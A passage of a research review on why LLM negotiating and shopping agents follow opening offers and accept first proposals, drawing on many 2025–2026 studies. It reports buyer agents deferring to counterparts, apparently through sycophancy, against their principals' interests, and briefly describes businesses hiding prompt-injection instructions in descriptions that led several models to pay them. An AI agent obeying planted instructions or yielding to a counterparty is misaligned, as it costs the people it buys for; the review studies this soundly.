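Evidence from outside negotiation doesn't favour reasoning models either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave 30 short judgement problems, five of them about anchoring, to reasoning models from four families and to a matched model without reasoning from each family. The limit on reasoning varied from zero to 8,192 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). Across six biases, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts in every family, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Anchoring was strong overall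 (d = 1.89), and no increase in reasoning reduced it on all five anchoring problems. Five problems are few, and none involved bargaining, but together with the result for o1 they make it unsafe to assume that a reasoning model will resist a high opening offer unaided.

### Satisfaction and personality

After each negotiation, both agents answered a 16-item questionnaire that psychologists had designed for people. It covers the outcome, the self, the process and the relationship, on a scale from 1 to 7. The buyers' answers barely changed when they paid more. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3, no average score moved by more than 0.12 between the baseline and the high-opening condition. GPT-4o's score for the process rose from 5.30 to 5.42. In 32 of 50 cases that the researchers examined more closely, GPT-4o paid more as a buyer after the high opening but was more satisfied.

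In the apartment example, after paying $2,450 instead of $2,150, the buyer scored its own outcome lower, 4 instead of 5, but scored the process and the relationship higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a buyer counts a large reduction from a high opening as a success. They compare this with findings that people's satisfaction can diverge from what they earn. Unlike the models, people in the meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues felt worse on average about a negotiation after an ambitious opening.

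The sellers' answers show that these scores are unreliable. As a seller, GPT-4 rated its satisfaction with the outcome at 4.60 on average in the baseline and 4.98 after opening high, which looks like a response to a better price. The researchers later gave the models the finished dialogues and had them complete the questionnaire five more times. The repeated answers agreed closely with each other, but GPT-4's average was 4.99 for the baseline and 4.91 for the high opening, so the rise disappeared. Some other averages moved by a full point. A principal therefore can't rely on an agent's own rating to find out whether the agent overpaid.

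The study also tested whether an agent's personality affects its sensitivity to the opening. Each prompt contained 15 adjectives based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The apartment buyer, for example, was described as "very timid" and "very altruistic". For six models, the researchers correlated the strength of each trait with the loss of utility after a high opening. All 30 correlations lay between −0.09 and 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

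With 322 pairs of negotiations, a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant, so a strong link is unlikely, though a weak one could still exist. Each loss is the difference between two single negotiations, and a model's behaviour varies from run to run, which makes real correlations look smaller. Earlier studies of people, none of them about price negotiation, disagree about whether personality matters for anchoring.

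### What the seller does after opening

The main weakness of the experiment is that its instruction may have changed more than the seller's opening offer. The seller's prompt presented a high opening as a way "to gain an advantage in the negotiation". A model given this prompt may also concede less, praise the goods more or hold out longer. The high opening would then account for only part of the fall in the buyer's utility, with the rest due to the seller's tougher bargaining.

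The apartment transcripts suggest that a higher opening led the buyer to settle at a worse price at least once. In the baseline, the seller opened at $2,550, cut its price by $250 and then by $150, and the buyer accepted $2,150. When the seller opened at $2,750, it cut its price by $100 and then by $200, and the buyer accepted $2,450. If the seller had conceded $400 in total, as it did in the baseline, the price would have been $2,350, so $100 of the $300 increase came from smaller concessions.

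These two negotiations give an anchoring index of 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5. An index above 1 means the final price rose by more than the opening price did, so it is hard to attribute the whole rise to the buyer's response to the opening price. In all four published transcripts for the apartment, the buyer's first counteroffer was its own target of $1,530, whether the seller had opened at $2,550, $2,750 or $2,850.

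The agreements also differed in content. In the high-opening negotiation, the seller offered to look into including some utilities and more flexible lease terms, and the buyer mentioned both when it accepted. The buyer's prompt allowed it to pay more for perks, so some of the extra $300 may have been for these. A difference in final prices can therefore reflect several changes in the seller's behaviour, though two conversations can't show how common any of this was in the other negotiations.

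Takenami and colleagues report utilities rather than average opening and final prices, so their main results can't be used to calculate an anchoring index. Their data support the practical conclusion that a seller's agent instructed to open high gets higher prices from a buyer's agent, but how far the buyer's agent is anchored is less certain.

### The same camera at $520 and $550

AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets for testing buyers' agents, varies the opening price without telling the seller to exploit anchoring. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the seller of a camera opened at $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer opened instead. The buyers were Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models because the same results had already appeared in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025). The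 later paper uses newer models in other experiments.

The anchoring index in the last column is the difference between the two prices paid to a seller that opened, divided by $30.

| Buyer | Average price, seller opens at $520 | Seller opens at $550 | Buyer opens | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432.10 | $444.60 | $422.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455.40 | $470.20 | $434.70 | 0.49 |
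| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476.00 | $481.40 | $485.60 | 0.18 |

All three models paid more after the higher opening. For the two Pro models, the price rose by 40 to 50 cents for each extra dollar in the opening offer. For Flash, it rose by only 18 cents, but Flash paid the most after either opening. A model can therefore be less affected by the opening offer and still bargain poorly, so a principal who wants to pay less should consider the final price as well as how much it changes with the opening.

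Oh and colleagues conclude that a buyer may gain from opening first. When they opened, 1.5 Pro paid $9.50 less and 1.0 Pro paid $20.70 less than when the seller opened at $520. But Flash paid $9.60 more when it opened, its highest price in the test.

An unambitious first offer could explain such a result, as it sometimes does among people. In a sample dialogue about a camera, GPT-4o-mini had a budget of $500 and answered the seller's $550 with $480. It then lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, went back up to $480, and bought the camera at that price. The seller would have taken anything above $400, so the buyer's first offer gave up about $80 of the $100 bargaining zone before the seller made any concession.

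The differences in price are small for the amount of data. Oh and colleagues ran ten negotiations for each pair of models and reported average prices without any measure of how much prices varied. The $5.40 rise for Flash could easily be due to chance. The agreement between the two Pro models is somewhat stronger evidence, though three related models from one company are a narrow sample.

The averages also leave out failed negotiations, which may bias them in the same way as in the human studies. Across all products in the benchmark's ordinary market, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal in 72% of negotiations and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 62%.

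The test still doesn't fully separate the effect of the opening from the effect of what the seller does next. In the sample dialogue, the seller's private reasoning mentions a list price of $550 and a decision to start there. A seller with a list price of $520 has that lower figure in its prompt throughout the negotiation and may accept a lower price. The index would then include the list price's effect on the seller's concessions as well as the opening's effect on the buyer.

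### Openings from a formula and first replies

A scripted counterpart could remove this uncertainty. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test of negotiating agents, calculates the counterpart's first offer by starting from the counterpart's reservation price and adding a degree of harshness. The harshness is random and hidden from the tested agent, to stop it from working out the reservation price from the first offer.

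Researchers could use the same method to test anchoring, by comparing what an agent pays after harsh and mild openings from counterparts with the same reservation price. The counterparts' later concessions would have to be independent of how harshly they opened. The method would also show how much an agent should respond to the opening. When harshness is random, the first offer still carries some information about the reservation price, so a sensible agent should take it into account without treating it as an exact guide to that price.

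Another approach is to measure the other side's first reply. The party that opened hasn't yet had a chance to make or refuse a concession, so tougher bargaining after the opening can't explain an effect on that reply. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports such replies from simulated markets in which several agents buy and sell. Agents on the same side as the first offer have to improve on it to trade, so their prices follow it mechanically. Agents on the opposite side face no such constraint, but their first offers still clustered closely around the first offer in the market.

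It also differs from the apartment transcripts, where the buyer's first counteroffer was the same after every opening. Those buyers had a target price in their prompts and started from it, which may have kept the opening from affecting their first counteroffer but not the price they finally accepted.

When a negotiation covers several terms, an opening offer can affect more than the price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several attributes that the two sides valued differently. When the agents had information about what the other side valued, their reasoning reflected it accurately and early, but they seldom used it to trade something they cared little about for something they wanted more. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening positions rather than on how much each attribute was worth to each side.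 Following the opening can therefore make agents miss trades that would have left both principals better off.

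## Why do language models follow the opening offer?

At least three processes could make an agreed price move with the opening offer. The two agents may split the difference between their positions, so a more extreme position on one side shifts the result. The opening offer may change the model's estimate of what the goods are worth. Training may also have given the model a habit of yielding to whoever it is talking to. In addition, a buyer's agent may reasonably take a high price as a sign of quality. These explanations concern anchoring between two parties, not the choice among several sellers.

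### Splitting the difference

Suppose a buyer opens at $60, a seller opens at $100, and each concedes as much as the other. They meet at the midpoint, $80. If the seller opens at $120 instead, they meet at $90:

(100 + 60) ÷ 2 = 80

(120 + 60) ÷ 2 = 90

The price rises by half of the extra $20, so the anchoring index is 0.5. This can happen even when neither agent misjudges the goods.

The index is 0.5 only if the buyer's opening stays the same and both sides concede equally. A buyer that covers 30% of the gap pays $72 when the seller opens at $100 and $78 when the seller opens at $120, an index of 0.3. If the buyer answers $120 with $70 instead of $60, and the two sides concede equally, they meet at $95, an index of 0.75. If the buyer answers with $40, it still pays $80, so the seller gains nothing from opening higher.

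In the camera test by Oh and colleagues, the two Gemini Pro buyers had indices of 0.42 and 0.49, close to what the midpoint rule predicts, but Gemini 1.5 Flash had only 0.18. The four apartment transcripts from Takenami and colleagues fit the rule less well. The buyer's first counteroffer was $1,530 in all of them, so the midpoint is easy to calculate.

| Buyer and condition | Seller's opening | Midpoint | Agreed price |
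|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, baseline | $2,550 | $2,040 | $2,150 |
| GPT-4o, high opening | $2,750 | $2,140 | $2,450 |
| GPT-4o, warned | $2,850 | $2,190 | $2,400 |
| o1, warned | $2,850 | $2,190 | $1,950 |

GPT-4o paid more than the midpoint every time, and o1 paid $240 less. Raising the opening offer from $2,550 to $2,750 added $300 to the price, three times the $100 expected under the midpoint rule.

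### When the buyer opens lower

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a larger set of price paths in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, which tests a method called tool-mediated interaction (TMI). In ordinary dialogue, a model receives the counterpart's replies in the same form as messages from a user. Under TMI, the model sends each message by calling a software tool and receives the counterpart's reply as the tool's result. It also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, which ordinary dialogue discards. Its parameters, goals and permitted actions stay the same.

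In the price negotiations, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash played the buyer and GPT-6-Luna played the seller. Each buyer negotiated 200 assignments, based on 85 second-hand listings, three times per condition. The buyer spoke first, and its prompt included the listing price and its own target price. The results therefore concern how closely the agreed price follows the buyer's opening offer, whereas most of the earlier tests varied the seller's.

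Buyers opened lower under TMI than in ordinary dialogue with reasoning. The table gives the differences in percentage points of the listing price. "Later movement" is the distance from the buyer's opening to the agreed price.

| Buyer | Assignments compared | Opening | Later movement | Agreed price | Change in price ÷ change in opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30 | −5.62 | +3.28 | −2.35 | 0.42 |
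| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 101 | −1.85 | +0.29 | −1.56 | 0.84 |
| Average of the two | – | −3.74 | +1.78 | −1.95 | 0.52 |

For an item listed at $1,000, the average TMI buyer opened about $37 lower, conceded about $18 more, and paid about $20 less. The difference in price was 0.52 times the difference in opening offers, close to the 0.5 that the midpoint rule predicts.

However, the average combines two quite different results. Qwen lost more than half of its lower opening during the bargaining, while DeepSeek kept 84% of its own. The models also differ in the comparison with ordinary dialogue without reasoning, where the ratios are 0.43 for Qwen and 0.79 for DeepSeek, though only seven of Qwen's assignments qualified for that comparison.

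The ratio is also not a true anchoring index because the experimenters did not set the openings. TMI may have changed how buyers bargained throughout the conversation. A buyer that opens lower and also concedes more slowly will get a lower price for both reasons, which raises the ratio. Chen and colleagues claim only that lower openings and lower prices went together.

The comparison covers only 30 of 200 assignments for Qwen and 101 for DeepSeek. An assignment was included only if, in all three repeats under both conditions, a program could identify the buyer's opening and the two sides reached agreement. Low openings that ended without a deal therefore don't count against the buyer. In examples from a separate role-play in the same study, twelve buyers who wanted an item for about $14 opened below that price. The ten using TMI all bought the item, for between $14.50 and $16, but the two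 in ordinary dialogue withdrew.

### Unequal concessions

The midpoint rule depends on equal concessions, and language-model agents often concede unequally. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) compares negotiations in English and Korean. The buyers' first offers differed by only 0.024 between the languages on a normalised price scale, with a confidence interval that included zero. But the agreed price averaged 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean (lower is better for the buyer).

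The difference arose after the opening. In Korean, sellers conceded more, by 35% of the distance between the two sides' target prices, and buyers conceded less, by about 9%. These prices show that similar opening offers from buyers can lead to very different results. They don't show that Korean gets buyers a better price in general, because they come from only 279 agreements and the language affected which negotiations ended in a deal.

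*TERMS-Bench* gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6, as the seller, conceded little. Its reservation price was 49.6, and the buyer's was 82.6. Claude opened at 88, above the buyer's limit, and called it a fair starting point. It came down to 83 and then 79, pointing out each concession, and the buyer accepted 79, which gave Claude 89% of the bargaining zone. *TERMS-Bench* labels this behaviour "anchor-and-hold". It labels another group of models "accepters", which remain friendly while their offers drift towards the counterpart's number.

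If an anchor-and-hold seller meets an accepting buyer, the price will stay near the seller's opening offer. This could happen even if the buyer's estimate of the goods' value never changes, so a high anchoring index could simply reflect a habit of conceding. We would still need to explain that habit, as well as any effect of the opening offer on the buyer's first reply.

### Does the number change the model's own estimate?

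An opening offer could influence a model's estimate of what the goods are worth, as the theory of selective accessibility proposes for people. After a high opening offer, a buyer would make a higher first counteroffer and accept a higher price. A number that nobody offered, such as an unrelated figure in the prompt, could have the same effect.

Researchers can test for this with questions that involve no negotiation, so there is no difference to split. For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions with a language model's help, choosing ones whose answers the tested models were unlikely to know. In 60 of them, the model first judged whether a quantity was higher or lower than an anchor, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the quantity. In the other 40, the anchor was irrelevant.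 For example, the model read that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then estimated the weight of a pelican.

For the first kind of question, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers per anchor from most models and calculated an anchoring index from the median answers. The average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for the small Llama 3.2 1B. These averages are somewhat too high because shifts away from the anchor also counted as positive.

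Irrelevant numbers had less influence on the larger models. With GPT-4o, 37% of the higher-or-lower questions met the study's threshold for anchoring, compared with 13% of the questions with an irrelevant number. The 13% may overstate the number's influence, since a large enough change in either direction counted as anchoring. An opening offer is more like the higher-or-lower questions, because it concerns the same quantity that the buyer has to judge, and the buyer has to consider whether it is too high.

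### The shift in the model's probabilities

Most tests sample a model's answers, but a model assigns a probability to every possible answer before it produces one. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used these probabilities to study six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. He asked the models what percentage of United Nations members belonged to various groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. For each prompt, he calculated the probability of each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, then used these probabilities to calculate the model's average answer.

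With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, equivalent to an index of 0.13. The results varied greatly between questions. Across this and other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, Llama 2 7B's average answer rose by 53 points on one question and fell by 6 on another.

The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts: an introductory scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. For each of the eight ways to include or omit the other three parts, he calculated how much adding the anchor changed an answer's log probability, then averaged the eight changes. This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power.

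The two measures often gave conflicting results. With GPT-Neo 125M, a higher anchor always raised the average answer but usually reduced the anchor's Banzhaf value. This isn't strong evidence against anchoring, because the Banzhaf value reported is an average over all 101 answers. An anchor can make nearby answers more likely and others less likely, and these changes will partly cancel in the average. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about what happens inside the models.

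### Tracing the anchor through the network

Two other techniques do examine the inside of a model. Huang and colleagues used one of them, activation patching, on Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. Researchers record the model's internal activity during a normal run, disrupt the run, and then restore the original activity at one layer and one word at a time. If the original answer returns, the restored activity carried information that the answer depended on.

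The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through activity before the middle layers, and their effect was not clearly larger than that of the question's subject. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and occurs mainly while the model is still combining pieces of text into meaningful units.

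This conclusion rests on ten questions, chosen because they had produced anchoring. In the early layers, information about a number can also move from its own position to later words. Restoring activity at the number's position would then have no effect in later layers, even though the number still influenced the answer.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the connections between a model's components. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice problems with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each prompt gave one of the anchors in an opening sentence about a slot machine. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length.

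All four models they tested shifted towards the anchors. Between the low and the high anchor, the average answer moved by about 34% of the range of options for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, and by only about 9% for that of Llama 3.1 8B. (Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.)

Owusu and colleagues then estimated how much each connection contributed to shifting the model's preference from the correct answer toward the anchor. To check the ranking, they ran the model on the control prompt but replaced the activity of all except the top-ranked connections with activity from the anchored run. If those few connections restored most of the unanchored preference, the ranking had identified the ones that mattered. On a scale where 1 is best, their most reliable way of ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Ranking whole components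 instead scored between 0.36 and 0.71, so the effect is hard to attribute to a few faulty components.

About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and connections found with one anchor worked almost as well with the other. The important connections lay mostly in the earlier layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so the shallow pattern that Huang and colleagues found in a Llama model may not apply to other models.

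### From trivia questions to prices

These experiments show that a number can change a model's answer when nobody is bargaining, so splitting the difference cannot fully explain anchoring in language models. They don't show how much of the effect in a negotiation comes from shifted estimates. The studies of internal activity used short questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study by Owusu and colleagues also used a fixed list of options that included the anchor. A negotiating agent writes its own offers over many turns and has a reason to respond to the number.

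An agent's information about prices probably affects how closely it follows the opening offer. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that irrelevant numbers influenced models less when the models were more confident of their answers, even if those answers were wrong. If this applies to bargaining, an opening offer should affect an agent's estimates more when the agent has a vague mandate than when its prompt gives a definite price.

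This is consistent with the behavior of the apartment buyers, who always started from the target price in their prompts. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, agents' first offers did follow the other side's, as we would expect if those offers shifted the agents' estimates of what the goods were worth. But the agents may instead have started near the existing price because a deal seemed more likely there.

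Reasoning may also help less in a negotiation than in a quiz. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where anchoring was mild. A model can answer a quiz question without mentioning an irrelevant anchor, but a buyer's agent can hardly work out a reply without considering the seller's price.

### Habits from training

Language models learn from human writing, which includes haggling, advice on how to haggle, and stories in which two sides meet halfway. A model trained to continue such text may reproduce the usual response to a high price. Developers then train it further to be helpful, often using people's ratings of its answers, which may make it reluctant to refuse a request.

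Training could underlie both of the other explanations. A model might split the difference, or give estimates near a number it has seen, because people in its training text did the same. The evidence on training therefore mostly concerns when a bias arises, and little of it involves bargaining.

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that instruction tuning and training on human feedback either introduced biases or strengthened existing ones. It tested three biases, not including anchoring. One was the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome relative to a probable one. The results suggested that these biases came largely from the later stages of training.

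Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B. They started with each model after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and trained it separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases, including anchoring, which they tested with questions such as whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget to some purpose.

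Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had trained on two shared datasets. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that later training modifies them.

This is indirect evidence that models acquire such biases from human text. The comparison used the whole pattern of 32 biases, so anchoring could be an exception. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, and the experiment doesn't show which passages in that text, if any, produce anchoring.

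The two studies are compatible if pretraining creates a tendency and later training changes its strength. Owusu and colleagues found a similar mixture when they compared anchoring before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, both anchors had more effect on Qwen, while on Llama the low anchor had more effect and the high anchor less. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same before and after tuning, but those found in one version did not always work in the other. For low anchors in the original Qwen model, its own top connections restored 92% of the unanchored preference, while those from the tuned version restored only 29%.

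The difference between English and Korean negotiations could also come from training text, if writing in the two languages contains different ways of haggling and the model learned to concede differently in each. But the agents' messages may have differed in other ways, such as how polite or insistent they were.

### Agreeable answers

Models often agree with people who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, looking for the sentences in a model's reasoning that committed it to agreeing with a user's incorrect suggestion. They call these sentences "anchors", a use of the term unrelated to opening offers. A simple classifier could detect these sentences from the models' internal activity with 74% to 85% accuracy.

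A negotiating agent might treat its counterpart as it would a user. In ordinary dialogue, the seller's messages arrive where a user's normally would, and developers have trained the model to satisfy users. A seller who insists on $120 may then benefit from training meant to serve the agent's own principal. The friendly "accepter" models in *TERMS-Bench* fit this explanation, although their polite language doesn't show that politeness caused their concessions.

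The TMI experiment gives a further hint, because it moved the counterpart's messages out of the user's position. Chen and colleagues scored each deal from the buyer's side, with 0 for a price halfway between the two targets and 1 for the buyer's target. Qwen averaged 0.51 in ordinary dialogue with reasoning and 0.73 under TMI. Keeping the earlier reasoning in ordinary dialogue raised the average only to 0.57, so better memory of that reasoning doesn't explain most of the gain from TMI.

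Less deference to the counterpart could explain the remaining gain. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to skills that models learn when they are trained to use tools over many steps, such as pursuing a goal through a series of actions. They didn't test for deference, so their data can't distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could do so by keeping the tool format and varying whether the replies are labelled as coming from the agent's principal or from an opposing party.

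### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to different expectations if researchers change one feature of a negotiation and keep the rest fixed.

| Change to the negotiation | If agents split the difference | If the number shifts the estimate | If training made the agent agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's prompt contains a high number that nobody offered | No change in price | Higher price | No change in price |
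| A scripted seller opens higher and never concedes | A buyer that only matches concessions does not move | Buyer offers more | Buyer offers more |
| After a high opening, a separate prompt asks the buyer what the goods are worth | Same estimate as after a low opening | Higher estimate | Same estimate as after a low opening |
| The buyer has reliable information about the market price | Opening has the same effect | Opening has less effect | Opening has the same effect |
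| The seller insists more firmly on the same price | No change in price | No change in price | Higher price |

Asking the buyer separately for its estimate of the value would be especially useful, because this measures the estimate without requiring a concession. Researchers would have to ask a copy of the agent that had read the opening offer, and keep its answer from the seller. Otherwise, the buyer might understate its estimate as a bargaining tactic or overstate it to please the seller.

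The scripted seller in the table could be the one that Petrowsky and colleagues used with people. Those people made higher counteroffers after a higher opening, which is difficult to explain by splitting the difference alone. Researchers could also train copies of one model on bargaining transcripts that differ only in how far buyers follow the opening offer. If the copies then bargained differently, this would be direct evidence that models learn the behaviour from examples.

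## Why do shopping agents in simulated marketplaces take the first proposal?

When several sellers compete, a buyer's agent has to decide when to stop looking as well as what price to accept. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues released in October 2025, most agents stopped at the first proposal. The first seller to send one got 60% to 100% of purchases, depending on the model and the goods. This is good evidence that agents tend to take the first proposal, at least with models from 2025, but weaker evidence that this hurts buyers, who lose out only if a later proposal would have been better.

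### From a request to a payment

Each simulated customer wants one to three items from a business with one or two particular amenities. In the restaurant market, for example, one customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. In a second market, customers hire home-improvement contractors and ask for attributes such as multilingual staff.

The larger version of each market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The program that generates the data builds about three businesses around each customer's order and gives only some of them the right amenities, so very few of the 300 businesses suit any one customer.

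The customer's agent searches, exchanges messages with businesses, and pays for one of their order proposals. The search results contain only names and descriptions, so the agent has to message a business to learn its prices and amenities.

The *Agents* page of Microsoft's documentation for the software describes the loop in which each agent runs. At every step, the model playing the customer chooses one action and the software carries it out. A business's agent checks for messages, answers any it finds, and otherwise sleeps for a fixed interval before checking again. The loop allows the customer's agent to pay before all the businesses have replied. The protocol also has no separate action for waiting, so the customer's agent has to keep fetching its messages to get more proposals.

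Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every required item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, their value to the customer is $22. Buying them for $11 gives a utility of $11, and buying them for $9 gives $13. Paying $9 at a restaurant without the required live music gives −$9, because fit is 0 and the customer has still spent the money.

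Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. The formula has no term for time, so waiting does not lower an agent's score.

The study covers six proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three smaller models that anyone can download (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B). Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, but did not include every model in every experiment.

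### Listed first or answering first

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of list order separately from order of arrival by using three identical businesses and changing only their positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the business listed last 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors, compared with the 33.3% expected if it chose each position equally often.

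The order in which proposals arrived therefore strongly affected the larger models, but the order of the search results hardly did. This is likely because search results arrive together, so a model can compare them in a single step. Proposals arrive separately, and to compare them a model must first hold off on paying for the one it already has.

Evidence from hotel bookings also shows that many models can compare offers placed side by side. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between two or three real New York hotels, thousands of times, and repeated each task with the hotels in a different order. Five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, almost regardless of what it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels' features enough for Kireyev to estimate their preferences,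 although two showed no meaningful response to price.

Kireyev treats first-proposal acceptance as a related order effect, and holds that a model's choices can reveal preferences only if they are free of such effects. But his prompts list all the hotels at once, so they test the effect of list order. A model could choose carefully between two hotels in one prompt and still accept the first proposal it receives in a marketplace.

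### How often the first proposal won

The table shows the share of purchases that went to each proposal, in order of arrival. Bansal and colleagues published these values in Microsoft's post about the study, apparently for only one of the two markets.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
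| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for Qwen3-14B reflect a general failure to buy. It often ended a session without paying, so its results don't show which proposal it preferred.

The paper also reports that results vary by market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal 100% of the time in at least one condition, presumably in the market that the table leaves out. GPT-4.1 took the first proposal least often. Among contractors, it chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, which leaves up to 26.7% for the second.

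All these shares are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made only 15 purchases, perhaps three in each of the five runs. If so, one purchase changes a share by 6.7 percentage points, which is the whole gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the table. The ranking of the models is therefore unreliable.

The preference for the first proposal is much harder to explain by chance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the first of three proposals won 12 of 15 purchases. If all three were equally likely to win, the first would win at least 12 about once in 3,500 such tests. GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal in 9 of 15 purchases, which is weaker evidence because chance would produce at least 9 about 3% of the time. These calculations assume that the purchases were independent, but they may not have been, because the runs were repeated with the same customers.

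Bansal and colleagues summarize the result as "10-30x advantages for response speed over quality". The multiple compares the share of the first proposal with the share of the third:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 93.3 ÷ 6.7 = 14
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 86.7 ÷ 6.7 = 13
- GPT-OSS-20B: 80 ÷ 6.7 = 12
- GPT-4.1, contractors: 60 ÷ 13.3 = 4.5

The paper reports that GPT-4.1 falls well below the stated range. The ratio is undefined for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, which never chose the third proposal. With 15 purchases, a single model's ratio can be at most 14, so the upper part of the range must come from pooling or a larger sample. Together, the five models in the table that made purchases chose the first proposal 69 times and the third 3 times, a ratio of 23.

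Small changes in the counts can shift such ratios a lot when the smaller number is so close to zero. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had bought from the first seller 13 times instead of 14, and from the third twice instead of once, its ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5.

Comparing the first seller's share of purchases with an equal share gives a much smaller multiple than comparing it with the last seller's share. If one seller gets every purchase, it has three times an equal share when three sellers send proposals and ten times when ten do, so the multiple can't be higher than the number of sellers. This smaller multiple measures how much business a fast seller gains compared with a market in which speed doesn't matter, while the larger one is relevant to a seller that could move from last place to first.

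Prompt injection had as large an effect as response speed in Bansal and colleagues' manipulation experiments, although they write that speed outweighs every other competitive factor they measured. Some businesses hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions, and with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, all payments went to the business that did this. A description can influence the agent before it contacts any businesses, whereas arrival order can only affect its choice among those it has contacted.

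### Were the sellers identical?

Bansal and colleagues describe the three businesses as identical in the test of list order, but they don't report whether the proposals in the test of arrival order had the same price and met the same requirements. It's reasonable to assume the sellers were identical there too, because the paper presents the two tests as a pair.

If the sellers were identical, taking the first proposal didn't leave the customer worse off, though the agent took a risk because it didn't know that the other proposals would be no better. But in that case the experiment only compared fast and slow sellers of the same quality, so it doesn't show that agents chose "speed over quality". To show that, an experimenter would have to delay a better proposal and count how often agents accepted a worse one first.

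The paper and Microsoft's post also don't report the time between proposals. In the documented loop, it depends on how often each business's agent checks for messages and how long its model takes to write a reply. If proposals arrived a second apart, the shopping agent could have had all three after fetching its messages once or twice more. If they arrived minutes apart, it might have fetched its messages several times and found nothing, which could suggest that no other business would answer.

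What the result means also depends on whether the prompt encouraged the agent to finish promptly or told it to compare proposals. Bansal and colleagues describe the agent's goal but don't quote any instruction about how many proposals to collect.

The share of agents that took the first proposal doesn't show what they had read before they paid. In a recorded talk about his and his colleagues' work, Gagan Bansal reported that 80% to 100% of agents took the first proposal and never looked at the alternatives. That is the most likely explanation for a 100% share, but an agent that received two proposals together, read both and chose the earlier one would count towards the same percentage.

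### The cost of stopping early

When sellers differ only in price, the expected cost of taking the first proposal is easy to calculate. Suppose three suitable sellers set their prices independently, and any price from $8 to $12 is equally likely. The first proposal then averages $10. The lowest of n such prices averages

8 + 4 ÷ (n + 1)

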